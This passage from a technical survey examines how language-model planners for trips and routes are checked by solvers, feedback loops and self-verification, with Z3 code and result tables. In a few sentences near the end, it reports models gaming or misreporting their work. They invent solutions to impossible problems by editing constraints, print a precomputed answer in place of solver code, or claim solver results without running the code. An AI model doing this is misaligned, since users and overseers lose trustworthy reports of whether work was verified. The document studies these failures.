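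The checker in *ATLAS* is itself a language model, so its judgment that no plan can work is not a proof. The system also returned a plan for every request, and more than half of those plans broke a constraint. In a separate test with live web searches, only 26.1% of its plans passed at first, but 83.9% passed after three turns in which the experimenters sent back errors their own evaluation had found. An ordinary agent with the same kind of help reached 58.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from fixing errors that *ATLAS*'s own checker had missed or failed to get corrected.

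### When to stop

A loop can continue after a plan passes to look for a better one, but it has to keep the plan that passed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show the effect of not keeping it in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, where they compared two stopping rules in a loop of up to five rounds on block-stacking problems.

| Stop at | Feasible final plans | Shortest possible final plans |
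|---|---|---|
| The first feasible plan | 71.3% | 50.7% |
| A plan of the shortest possible length | 63.2% | 54.7% |

Looking for the shortest plan produced more shortest plans but lost some feasible ones, because later changes broke plans that had already worked. A program that saves the best passing plan avoids this loss. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) describes a system that keeps earlier versions of an itinerary and returns to one if a change fails.

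The system in *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models* (Shim and Wei, 2026) also keeps the best valid answer. Once the model has found a valid route through a list of cities, the system asks it for a shorter one and compares them. This made routes 5% to 9% shorter on average than the model's own earlier ones, depending on the type of problem, but it doesn't show how close the final routes were to the shortest possible.

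In the four-sight example, the controller could accept the plan A, C, report its score of 19 and prompt the model for a higher-scoring plan. If another program supplied the upper bound of 27, the controller could stop as soon as the model proposed A, B, C. Without an upper bound, it would have to stop at a limit on time or money.

More rounds can make up for a weaker model. In Valmeekam and colleagues' comparison on meeting scheduling, GPT-4o mini solved 97% of the problems in a loop of up to 50 rounds, at a total cost of $2.48. The stronger o1-mini solved 94% with one attempt per problem, for $2.70 in total.

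If no plan passes before the rounds run out, the controller shouldn't return the last plan unchanged. It can drop the stops that cause errors, as long as the traveller didn't require them, or pass the problem to a solver. Otherwise it should report which rules it couldn't satisfy, but not that no plan exists.

### Whether the model can check its own plan

The loop would be much easier to build if the model could check its own answers. Stechly and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 as the checker in place of the sound program.

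| | One attempt | Loop with self-checking | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Self-checking did the most damage in graph colouring, because GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer and went on to worse ones. A short calculation shows when self-checking should help. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $f$ the share of right answers the model rejects, and $g$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the model gets one retry, and the retry is as likely to be right as the first attempt, its success rate changes by

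$$p(1-p)(1-f-g).$$

Self-checking therefore helps when $f+g$ is below 1. The sum is 0.34 for Blocksworld, where the loop helped, and 1.02 for graph colouring, where it made results worse. GPT-4 rarely succeeded in the other two tasks, so self-checking could make little difference there.

Later work is more favourable. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) prompts the model to reason through a plan before giving one of three fixed verdicts. Shim and Wei report that, in a test with 800 runs, 95.38% of GPT-4-Turbo's routes were valid with what they call self-verification and 85.63% without it.

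That result is weaker evidence for self-checking than it looks. For known types of problem, three of the four tested, Shim and Wei describe an external check that tests each constraint as a mathematical inequality and tells the model which one it broke. The model has to judge its own route only for new types of problem, and the 95.38% figure doesn't separate these from the known types. The rules were also simple, such as visiting each city once and ending at the right place, and none of the problem types they describe includes opening hours. With more than 15 to 20 cities, most models struggled to produce valid routes. The check still found the errors, but the models couldn't reliably correct them.

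The early results don't settle the question for current models either. GPT-4 lacked the training in step-by-step reasoning that later models have had, and GPT-5.6's timetables in *TREK* suggest that such models can keep track of time much better. The answer depends on how often a given model wrongly rejects or accepts the kind of plans it has to check.

### Fixed rules instead of another prompt

*Iti-Validator* tried returning errors to the model but abandoned the method. Three models planned air trips through four cities, and a program checked the times against real flight durations. When a trip failed, the program listed the errors and asked the model for a new version, up to three times. Many trips still failed because the models corrected some errors but left or introduced others.

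The published prompt may partly explain the failure. Its instructions were to allow the flight time plus one hour and no more, but the checker required the flight time plus four hours. A model that followed the instructions exactly would fail on every flight, and the retry prompt repeated those instructions after the list of errors. The failure is therefore poor evidence that models can't repair a timetable.

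The final system corrects the times with fixed rules.

| Fault | What the program changes |
|---|---|
| Too little time for a flight | Moves the arrival later, to the earliest possible time |
| More than twice the minimum time | Moves the arrival earlier, to twice the minimum after departure |
| Arrival in the next city before leaving the last | Moves the rest of the trip later |
| Stay of less than two days | Moves the departure later |

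Suppose a journey takes at least eight hours, but the plan has the traveller leave at 10:00 and arrive at 14:00. The program moves the arrival to 18:00. If the traveller was due to leave exactly two days after the original arrival, the stay is now four hours too short, so the program moves that departure too. This can delay the rest of the trip.

These rules never change the cities or their order. They work because nothing in the trip has a deadline, so the program can always push later stops back. It could not always do so if the trip had a return date or a museum had a last entry time. In the draft A, C, B, the same method would move the visit to B to 13:15, too late for the visitor to get in.

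## Having the model write the problem and a solver find the plan

A program that only moves visits later can't fix the draft A, C, B, because the stops need a different order. A solver can find that order if it receives the trip as variables and constraints. In the systems below, a language model writes them from the traveller's request, and the solver returns either a plan or a proof that no plan exists. This prevents the model from putting the stops in a bad order, but the model can still describe the wrong problem.

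### The example as SMT code

An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false statements, for purely logical problems and an SMT solver for those involving arithmetic or time. Trips need arithmetic, so the following request to see A, B and C is written for Z3, a free SMT solver from Microsoft, with times in minutes after 09:00.

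```
from z3 import *
a, b, c = Ints("start_A start_B start_C")
s = Solver()

s.add(a >= 20,  a <= 60)     # A: 20 min from hotel, last entry 10:00
s.add(b >= 60,  b <= 240)    # B: entry 10:00 to 13:00
s.add(c >= 120, c <= 210)    # C: entry 11:00 to 12:30

s.add(Or(a + 90 + 15 <= b,  b + 60 + 15 <= a))   # A then B, or B then A
s.add(Or(a + 90 + 35 <= c,  c + 90 + 35 <= a))   # A then C, or C then A
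s.add(Or(b + 60 + 20 <= c,  c + 90 + 20 <= b))   # B then C, or C then B

s.add(a + 90 + 20 <= 360, b + 60 + 25 <= 360, c + 90 + 30 <= 360)
s.check()                    # sat: a plan exists
```

The final constraint requires the traveller to be back at the hotel by 15:00, whichever sight comes last. Each `Or` allows two orders. The logical part of Z3 picks one alternative from each `Or`, and the arithmetic part tests whether the resulting inequalities can all hold together.

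Suppose Z3 first picks the order A, C, B. A can't start before minute 20, so C can't start before minute 145 and B can't start before minute 255, which is after B's last entry at minute 240. Z3 records that "A then C" and "C then B" can't both hold and never tries that combination again. Everything fits with B before C. Z3 then returns a start time for each sight, which for A may be any time from 09:20 to 09:25.

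An SMT solver normally stops at the first plan that meets the constraints, while an optimiser looks for the plan with the highest score. The difference does not matter when the traveller requires all three sights. If the sights are optional, the code needs a yes-or-no variable for each, and a day spent entirely at the hotel meets every constraint. To get the best plan, a programmer can set a minimum total score and keep raising it until no plan meets it. In the four-sight example, Z3 would find a plan that scores at least 27 and prove that none scores 28 or more. Z3 also has an optimising mode that searches for the highest score itself.

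### From a request to Z3

Hao, Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind for *TravelPlanner*, described in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024, final version 2025). The model first turns the request into a list of steps in plain English. It then turns each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and adds constraints to a problem for the Z3 solver. Z3 searches for a plan, and the model puts the result into words.

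The prompt for writing steps contains three worked examples, each a request followed by its steps under nine headings, from destination cities to budget. The prompt for writing code pairs such steps with code that the researchers wrote. In one pair, for a three-day trip to one city, the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 2. The model adapted this to three journeys for a five-day trip to two cities. Its code fixes the first journey on day 0 and the last on day 4, and requires only that the journey between the two cities fall somewhere in the middle.

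Z3 chooses the day of that middle journey and the flights, lodgings, restaurants and sights, but not the cities. When a request names only a state, the code goes through the possible combinations of cities and builds a new Z3 problem for each.

The database has 3.8 million flights and 9,552 restaurants, so Hao and colleagues limited Z3 to 30 minutes on each request. Only 1.3% of the 1,180 requests reached that limit. On the smaller validation set of 180 requests, Z3 took 38 seconds on average. The whole process took about four minutes and cost $0.74 per request. Most of that time was the 167 seconds GPT-4 took to write the code.

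The table shows the results on the 1,000 test requests.

| Model | Requests with a plan | Plans that met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 without a solver | 100% | 4.4% |

Both columns are shares of all requests. The best result from returning errors to the model was 65%, with o1-preview on the validation set, so the solver made a large difference even with weaker models. GPT-4's success rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7% when Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase both prompts for each validation request.

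They also tried the method on four other kinds of problem, with 25 cases each. The prompts contained one travel example and a few lines about the new task, including some hints on how to encode it.

| Task | Best solution found |
|---|---|
| Pick ten blocks of certain colours with the highest total score | 92% |
| Divide tasks among three robots to finish as early as possible | 92% |
| Find the shortest route through ten cities | 100% |
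| Choose and visit stations in a warehouse over the shortest distance | 72% |

GPT-4o with search tools but no solver found the best solution in 4% of the block problems and none of the other problems. The solver method's failures came from errors in the code. In two block problems, the code didn't require ten different blocks, so Z3 picked the same high-scoring blocks more than once. In four warehouse problems, the code required one variable to have two values at once, which made solvable problems impossible.

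### What the guarantee covers

Hao and colleagues describe their method as "guaranteed to generate a plan if it exists". Every *TravelPlanner* request has a solution, but with Claude 3 Opus the method produced no plan for 4.6% of the test requests and a plan that broke a constraint for another 1.5%. The guarantee covers only the constraints as coded, which may not match the request. A plan that meets those constraints can still fail if the data are wrong, such as a museum's listed hours. The guarantee also holds only if Z3 finishes, because a solver that runs out of time has neither found a plan nor proved that none exists.

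A plan can also meet the constraints yet be one nobody would want. In an example from Hao and colleagues, three people from Atlanta ask for a five-day trip to two Minnesota cities on a budget of $7,900, without driving themselves. The plan has them take a 16-hour-and-26-minute taxi ride to Minneapolis, costing $1,821, then visit a sculpture garden and eat dinner in the city the same day. On the last day, they have breakfast and lunch in Minnesota before a taxi ride home that takes more than 17 hours.

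The plan is within budget, and none of the steps for this request limits the length of a journey. The steps only require Z3 to find an acceptable plan, so nothing in them favoured a flight. An objective that counted travel time would have favoured a flight if one was available. Hao and colleagues also suggest that the mixed-integer solvers described earlier would probably be faster than Z3 when every constraint and the objective are linear.

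### Finding out why no plan exists

Suppose the traveller insists on seeing A, C and D, has to be back at the hotel by 14:00, and has set a budget that easily covers the tickets. The visits take 225 minutes and travel on the shortest tour takes 90, which makes 315 minutes, but only 300 are available. A solver can prove that no plan exists, but the traveller also needs to know what to change.

An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that already cannot hold together. To get one from Z3, the programmer gives a label to each constraint that the traveller could change:

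```
s.assert_and_track(visit_A, "visit A")
s.assert_and_track(visit_C, "visit C")
s.assert_and_track(visit_D, "visit D")
s.assert_and_track(back <= 300, "back by 14:00")
s.assert_and_track(cost <= budget, "budget")
s.check()          # unsat: no plan exists
s.unsat_core()     # visit A, visit C, visit D, back by 14:00
```

The problem also includes travel times and visit lengths, but they don't appear in the core because they have no labels. The budget has a label, but it is also absent because it isn't part of the conflict.

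A core can contain constraints that aren't needed for the conflict. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, removes them by taking out one constraint at a time and testing the rest. If the rest still can't all be met, the constraint stays out for good. Otherwise it goes back in. The example has five constraints, so this takes only five tests. Taking out any of the three sights or the return time makes a plan possible, so those four go back. Taking out the budget leaves the problem impossible, so the budget stays out.

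Dropping any one sight or returning at 14:15 would make a plan possible again. The core doesn't show how much worse each change would make the trip, but an optimiser can work that out by solving the trip again with each change.

| Change | Best plan afterwards | Back at hotel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at 14:15 | A, C, D | 14:15 | 24 |
| C no longer required | A, B, D | 13:35 | 23 |
| A no longer required | D, B, C | 13:50 | 22 |
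| D no longer required | A, C | 13:25 | 19 |

Of the three sights, D is the worst one to give up, even though it has the lowest score, because nothing else fits in its place. Dropping A or C makes room for B.

A core can also reveal a mistake in the formalisation. *TripScore* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who asks for "Jiuzhaigou hotels", meaning hotels in that area. The generated constraint requires a hotel whose name is exactly "Jiuzhaigou", and no such hotel exists. A core containing that constraint would show that the translation is wrong and that the traveller's actual request may be possible.

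Sarkar had a model decide between these two explanations. When a program had no solution, the model received the core and had to either correct a constraint or confirm that the problem was impossible. The benchmark had 77 problems, such as seating plans and rosters, and 14 were impossible. When the solver reported only that no solution existed, a weaker model often kept editing its constraints until a solution appeared, and it gave false solutions to 79% of the impossible problems. When the model also received the core, that rate fell to 7%.

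A stronger model invented no solutions with either kind of message. When it reasoned step by step in words without a solver, it also invented no solutions to the impossible problems, and it handled 98.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 89.6% when it wrote constraints and received cores. For problems this small, accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to add a solver, but a solver also provides a proof that someone else can check.

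### Negotiating a change

Hao and colleagues use the core to negotiate with the traveller. In one case the core showed that the first journey had no valid flight. The model looked up flights between St. Petersburg and Rockford, found none, searched for other destinations and suggested one. If the traveller accepts a suggestion, the model changes the code and Z3 runs again. If the traveller refuses, perhaps with a reason, the model suggests something else.

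Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and on 12 *TravelPlanner* requests that they had made impossible. One simulated traveller accepted every suggestion. Each of the others refused any suggestion that changed one particular thing, such as the budget, the airline or the destination, and gave that as the reason. A request counted as resolved if the system reached a feasible plan within a set number of rounds.

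With up to 20 rounds, the system resolved 81.6% of the Christmas requests and 91.7% of the altered ones, averaged over the different travellers. On the Christmas requests, the success rate was 92.3% with the traveller who accepted everything but only 61.5% with the one who wouldn't change the budget. The 91.7% is less precise than it looks because it comes from 55 successes in 60 runs on the same 12 requests.

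Many requests needed several rounds because a core shows only one conflict. Of the 39 Christmas requests, 27 were impossible for more than one reason, so fixing the first problem often exposed another. The system had resolved 63.7% of them after three rounds and 78.6% after ten.

To see which parts of the system mattered, Hao and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Up to ten rounds | Christmas trips | Altered *TravelPlanner* requests |
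|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Model doesn't see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Traveller answers only yes or no | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver (one round only) | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The model clearly did better on the Christmas trips when it saw the core. For the altered requests, the difference is only three runs out of 60. The last row exaggerates the solver's value, because the model without a solver made all its suggestions in a single round.

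Counting "resolved" requests also does not measure how much the traveller had to give up. If the model suggested doubling the budget when another $50 would have been enough, and the traveller agreed, the request would still count as resolved. For budgets, the system could avoid this by having the solver find the smallest increase that makes a plan possible and offering that.

An agent also has to judge when to negotiate. *Trip+* instructs agents to ask a question when a new hard constraint conflicts with an earlier one and the traveller hasn't said which matters more. If the traveller insists on both, or has asked for no further questions, the agent should say that no solution exists. A core makes the question easy to write. In the example, the agent would ask whether the traveller would rather drop A, C or D, or come back 15 minutes later.

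### When the model fills in a form

Hao and colleagues let the model write nearly all the code that defines the problem. In other systems, people write the constraints once and the model supplies only the data.

*TRIP-PAL* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, has the model list sights with a score and a visit length for each. An automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then finds the best tour under fixed rules. Hao and colleagues' system hardly chooses among sights. Its code requires one sight a day and, unless the traveller has named a type, accepts any sight in the city that isn't already in the plan. *TRIP-PAL* is therefore closer to the tourist trip design problem, where the main decision is which sights to visit.

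*To the Globe (TTG)*, from Meta, plans flights and hotels. A model trained for the task turns the request into a form with fixed fields, such as cabin class and hotel rating, and a mixed-integer solver finds the cheapest trip. The system replies in about five seconds, of which the solver takes about half a second. Hao and colleagues' system takes four minutes.

About 8% of the forms contained an error. To measure the effect of these errors, the Meta team divided the lowest possible cost by the cost of the trip the system chose, and scored any trip that broke a constraint as zero. The average score was 0.979 over all requests and 0.726 over those with an error in the form. Errors became more common as requests grew longer. With four conditions on the flight, 95.9% of the forms were right, but with seven or eight, fewer than 80% were.

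These requests were unusually tidy because the team generated the forms first, had Llama 3 write a request from each one, and discarded the roughly 27% of pairs in which the request and the form disagreed. Some of the remaining errors came from the requests rather than the translating model, since Llama 3 had often left out a condition. Real travellers probably leave out more. Still, when 1,385 frequent travellers rated sample itineraries, 53% of the ratings gave the top mark for satisfying the request.

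Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, try to infer preferences that travellers don't mention. In their system, a model reads up to 25 of a user's old Google reviews and picks out the five features the user most often likes and the five they most often dislike. The model then judges which of these features each attraction has. An attraction gets 10 points for each liked feature it has and 20 for each disliked feature it lacks, and a solver uses the scores to build the trip. The system met every constraint in 96.6% of 1,000 test requests, compared with 0.4% when GPT-4o wrote the plan directly.

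Oddly, the weights give a score of 100 to an attraction with none of the ten features, but only 90 to one with everything the user likes and three things they dislike. A person who loves historic houses could be sent to a bland park because the historic house has no café, little parking and expensive tickets.

The solver also has little to decide about the sights. In the printed programme, attractions cost nothing and take no time, and the plan may include up to three a day, so the solver can just take the highest-scoring ones up to that limit. The programme leaves out opening hours and the distances between sights, which make a tourist's day hard to plan. Shao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the plans suited the users, and they acknowledge that people still need to evaluate the plans.

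*LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) has the model fill in an orienteering problem. The user describes their interests, GPT-4 suggests sights, and the user picks some of them. GPT-4 then gives each sight a score from 0 to 10 and a visit length. Travel times come from Google Maps, the user enters the time limit, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, finds the route. The user can then change their preferences and run it again.

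Twelve people planned day trips with two versions of *LAPPI* and, for comparison, one with Google Maps, Google Search, ChatGPT and a spreadsheet. They had 20 minutes to plan each trip, in a city they had never visited. They rated both versions of *LAPPI* as easier and more efficient than the usual tools and had more confidence in the plans. Four of the 12 plans from the usual tools ran over the ten-hour maximum, while none of the *LAPPI* plans exceeded their limit. But the participants didn't rate the *LAPPI* plans as significantly closer to their preferences. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

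Kuroki and colleagues also gave the same 24 orienteering problems to GPT-4 without a solver. GPT-4 kept to the time limit in 23 of them, so a checker would have passed nearly all of its routes, but they scored 26% lower on average than Gurobi's.

### When the model writes part of the search

Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026), in *CRAFT*, give the model more to write than a form but less than a whole program. Their system plans drives on real California roads from requests such as a trip in an electric car with 20% charge, stopping first at a pharmacy and then at a bank. The model first fills in a form with the stops, limits and objective. It then writes four short functions for a fixed search program:

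- `start` sets up what the search has to keep track of, such as the battery charge and the stops made so far.
- `expand` updates these after each stretch of road and rejects any move that breaks a constraint.
- `is_goal` recognises a finished route.
- `dominates` compares two partial routes to the same place, so that the search can discard one that can't lead to a better result.

Elmahallawy and Eldawy used 1,000 requests, 50 of them impossible, to compare *CRAFT* with LLMAP, an older system whose model only fills in a form.

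| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, *CRAFT* | 91.1% | 93.4% | 82.4% |
| Correct, LLMAP | 42.0% | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| Correct, model alone | 20.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| *CRAFT*: code errors and timeouts | 3.8% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| *CRAFT*: impossible requests recognised | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

One group of 200 requests asked for as many stops as possible within a time limit, which is a form of the orienteering problem. With GPT-4.1, *CRAFT* gave a correct route for 184 of them, and those routes were on average 1.4% short of the best possible result. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the average gap was 15%. On the other types of request, the average gap was at most 2.2%.

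The search program is separate from the model's code, so programmers can improve the search without involving the model. When Elmahallawy and Eldawy changed the search to explore roads towards the destination first, the success rate on 200 long trips rose from 75% to 92.5% with the same code from GPT-4.1. All the additional successes were on trips where the original search had run out of time.

But letting the model write `dominates` weakens the guarantee. If that function compares partial routes wrongly, the search can throw away the best route or even the only one. Elmahallawy and Eldawy don't verify the function. With GPT-4.1, the system reported that no route existed for 26 requests that did have one. Wrong constraints may have caused some of these errors instead, but either way, the system's report doesn't prove that no route exists. Hao and colleagues' model can also write wrong constraints,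 but it can't cause errors in Z3's search.

### Fixed formats or free code

The systems differ mainly in how much of the problem the model writes.

| System | The model writes | The solver |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Code for the variables and constraints | Z3 |
| *CRAFT* | A form and four functions | A fixed route search |
| *To the Globe* | A form with conditions on flights and hotels | Mixed-integer solver |
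| *Personal Travel Solver* | A form, and features of each attraction | Mixed-integer solver |
| *LAPPI* | Sights, scores and visit lengths | Gurobi |
| *TRIP-PAL* | Sights, scores and visit lengths | Automated planner |

A fixed format is easier to get right and to check, since a test can compare each field with a known answer. Programmers write the clock constraint once and test it thoroughly, so the model can't leave out the length of a visit. Travellers can also read the completed form, while few could read Z3 code. The format also makes the choice of model less important. LLMAP's results hardly changed between the three models, while *CRAFT*'s varied by 11 percentage points.

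The drawback is that a form can record only what its designers expected. LLMAP had no field for a car's battery, and it correctly answered only 92 of the 200 simplest electric-car requests, the ones that needed no charging stop. In *LAPPI*, a user can't ask for an early lunch, because the system solves an orienteering problem without time windows. Kuroki and colleagues point out that to the user such a request seems like a small change, and the user can't know that it turns the trip into a different kind of problem.

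Free code can handle these requests, which is why *CRAFT* did so much better than LLMAP on the mixed set. But on 1,000 requests of the type LLMAP was built for, both got about 76% correct when using two of the three models. *CRAFT* was clearly ahead only with GPT-4.1, at 92% to 78%. Free code may therefore add little when a form covers the request.

Combining a form with code seems to work better than code alone. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a form before it wrote the steps and the code, its success rate on the *TravelPlanner* test set rose from 90.2% to 97.0%. They attribute the improvement to the form helping the model pick out the important information.

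For sightseeing trips, it's probably best for people to write the constraints that every trip shares, such as travel times, opening hours and the budget, and for the model to add code only for unusual requests. Kuroki and colleagues propose something similar for *LAPPI*, where the model would write a new time window for the early lunch. If the model can add constraints but not change existing ones, a wrong constraint might rule out good plans or fail to secure the early lunch, but it couldn't lead the solver to accept a plan in which the traveller reaches a museum after its last entry.

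## Checking that the solver was given the right problem

Suppose the traveller in the four-sight example asks to be back at the hotel by 14:00, but the model writes 15:00 into the constraints. The solver returns A, B, C and proves that no plan scores more than 27. The proof is valid for a 15:00 deadline, but the plan brings the traveller back at 14:25, which is too late. With the correct deadline, the best plan is A, B, D, which ends at 13:35 and scores 23. A checker that used the model's constraints would also pass A, B, C, because it would use the same wrong deadline.

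### Writing the problem or answering it directly

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better when they write a problem out for a solver than when they answer it themselves. Of the six models tested, four reason at length before answering (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two don't (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds.

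| Problem | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | A meeting time when everyone is free |
| Trip planning | A route through several cities by direct flights, with a set number of days in each |
| Meeting planning | A day in San Francisco that meets as many friends as possible, each in one place during one period |
| Logic puzzles | Which person has which attribute, from a list of clues |

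Meeting planning is close to the tourist trip problem, with friends in place of sights.

The models either wrote the answer directly, wrote a Python program with its own search, or wrote code for the SMT solver Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model received the resulting message and could revise the program up to five times. In the three planning tasks, a plan counted as correct if it met every constraint on a list that Amonkar and colleagues wrote by hand.

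Models did worse writing a program than answering directly in most of the 24 combinations of model and problem. The abstract of the August 2026 version says 15, but the body reports 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the other two, which makes 16. Programs did consistently worse on trip planning, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with them on meeting planning. Models did better with Python than with Z3 code in 15 combinations, even though Z3 has built-in search, perhaps because they see far more ordinary Python in training.

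The counts don't show how large the differences were, and with 100 problems of each kind, a narrow win could be due to chance. But they cast doubt on the idea that describing a problem is easier than solving it.

### Why the programs failed

Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 cases in which Qwen3 or GPT-5 wrote a program with a semantic error. Most of the errors, including 95% of Qwen3's, were constraints with the wrong content. For instance, one program used 9:16 as a meeting time where the problem required 9:18. Missing constraints and faulty calls to the solver were much less common.

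Revision fixed most crashes and most failures to find a plan. It did not fix wrong plans, because a program that returns one produces no error message. Other researchers have found the same problem. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 21–31% of failures in optimisation tasks are pure coding errors, the kind that a solver's messages can help with. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on retail inventory problems with many interacting constraints. In the worst case, 91.1% of a model's programs ran and returned a feasible solution, but only 0.5% described the right problem.

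Feedback from a planner has the same limit. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write planning problems in PDDL, a standard language for automated planners. When the planner couldn't read or solve a problem, the system returned a diagnosis and the model made a small repair, up to five times. The planner could solve only 9.7% of the readable problems that Llama 3.1-8B wrote before training. Training on examples raised this to 80.1%, and feedback then added only 0.6 points. For the other three models, feedback added 1.7 to 7.9 points.

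In one example, the model left out a road between two places, so no truck could move and the planner reported failure. The planner's feedback can reveal this kind of omission because it makes the problem impossible to solve. But leaving out an attraction's last entry time makes the problem easier, so the planner still finds a plan and nothing triggers a repair.

Models often can't correct an error of meaning even when a message does report it. *From Language to Logic* (2026) describes a system that writes formal properties for computer chips. Feedback corrected 59.3% of its syntax failures, but of the 101 specifications with properties that proved false, only 20 recovered fully.

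Performance also fell as the number of constraints grew. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem, Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Researchers had expected added constraints to hurt formalisation less than direct answers, because the text to translate grows in proportion to the problem, while the number of possible plans grows far faster. A small error rate per constraint could explain the drop. A model that gets each constraint right 97% of the time gets all of them right in 74% of problems with ten constraints, but in only 30% of those with forty.

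Some programs contained no constraints. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 worked out a trip in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it. In the four-sight example, such a program's only working line would print "A 09:20, B 11:05, C 12:25". The plan may be right, but no solver has tested it. Amonkar and colleagues read 160 samples of reasoning and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's, and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's, were mainly about the code. In the rest, the model was trying to solve the problem itself. They suggest that this comes from training, which rewards reaching a solution.

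*Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found a related fault in which models reported results that matched a solver's without running the code. A planning system can prevent this by running the solver itself, but that doesn't stop a model from writing the answer into the program, because the program does run.

### Why systems built for one domain do better

These results seem to conflict with those of Hao and colleagues, whose system used GPT-4, an older model than any of the reasoning models above, and met every constraint in over 90% of *TravelPlanner* requests. Amonkar and colleagues left out such systems because they wanted to study general use. Their prompts showed only the output format, while Hao and colleagues gave their model travel code to adapt, and the model in *To the Globe* only had to fill in a form.

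The two studies also compare the solver with different models. One used GPT-4 alone, which rarely succeeded on *TravelPlanner*, so almost any working solver would have looked good beside it. The other used reasoning models, which are much harder to outperform.

In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write solver code for delivery routes, using templates written by experts. Its success rate on 700 problems rose from 0.6% to 93.0%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 95.0% with only a general prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 64.7%. The best general models may therefore no longer need a specialised system for standard problems, and Amonkar and colleagues' results may understate what current models can do.

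The trained model did less well on the problems most like a sightseeing day, which were round trips with time windows. It solved 74% of 50 such problems, a type missing from its training. In all of these figures, a program counts as correct if its best value matches the known one. Luo and colleagues show that a program can pass this test even when it is missing a constraint.

### Reading the constraints back

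The simplest remedy is to show the constraints to the traveller, who would probably notice "Return to the hotel by 15:00" if they had asked for 14:00. The text has to come from the code the solver will run. If the model writes it from the request instead, the text may give 14:00 while the code still contains 15:00. When the constraints have a fixed format, an ordinary program can turn them into sentences, which removes that risk.

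*SAC-Opt* (2025) automates the comparison. A model reconstructs the constraints from the finished code, and the system compares them with the ones it extracted earlier from the request. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports a 21.9% improvement on complex linear problems. In a chip design example from *SpecLoop* (2026), a model misdescribed how a counter resets. The system built a new circuit from that description, an equivalence checker found that the new circuit differed from the original, and the model corrected its mistake in the next round.

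Neither result shows how often a traveller would notice an error. Travellers would also struggle to spot omissions, because someone who doesn't know that B has a last entry time won't notice that it's missing from the list.

### Tracing each phrase to a constraint

Tracing is better at finding omissions. It means checking that every condition in the request or the records is covered by a constraint, and that every constraint comes from one of those conditions.

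| Request or record | Constraint in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We have to see A" | A is required | Match |
| "Back by 14:00" | Return by 15:00 | Wrong time |
| B's last entry is 13:00 | None | Omission |
| None | At most two sights | Invention |

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) builds part of this check into how the language model writes. The model first labels each number in the request and states its role, such as a limit or a cost, and a program confirms that the numbers appear in the text. When the model writes the constraints, it can refer to those numbers only by their labels. With this method, the model couldn't type 15:00 when the time in the request is 14:00. It could still attach 14:00 to the wrong event, such as the start of the last visit.

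*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) uses two percentages to measure how well the model's constraints match the required ones. Recall is the share of the required constraints that the model wrote, and precision is the share of the model's constraints that belong in the problem. High scores can be misleading. If a trip needs ten constraints and the model writes ten but gets the return time wrong, both scores are 90% even though the traveller gets back late.

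### Comparing two formalisations

Another way to find a misreading is to obtain two formalisations separately and run them on the same data. If one requires a return by 15:00 and the other by 14:00, their best scores are 27 and 23, so at least one formalisation is wrong.

Equal scores prove much less. In the original example, with a return by 15:00, a formalisation that omitted B's last entry would still have a best score of 27, because all four sights still wouldn't fit. The solver might then return either A, B, C or A, C, B. *SOVER* (2026) makes this point about optimisation models in general, and adds that equivalent models can have different best values, for example when one model doubles every score in the other.

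A stronger test has a solver look for a plan on which the two disagree. Write $F_1(x)$ for the statement that plan $x$ meets the first set of constraints, and $F_2(x)$ for the second. The solver searches for a plan that satisfies

$$F_1(x) \wedge \neg F_2(x),$$

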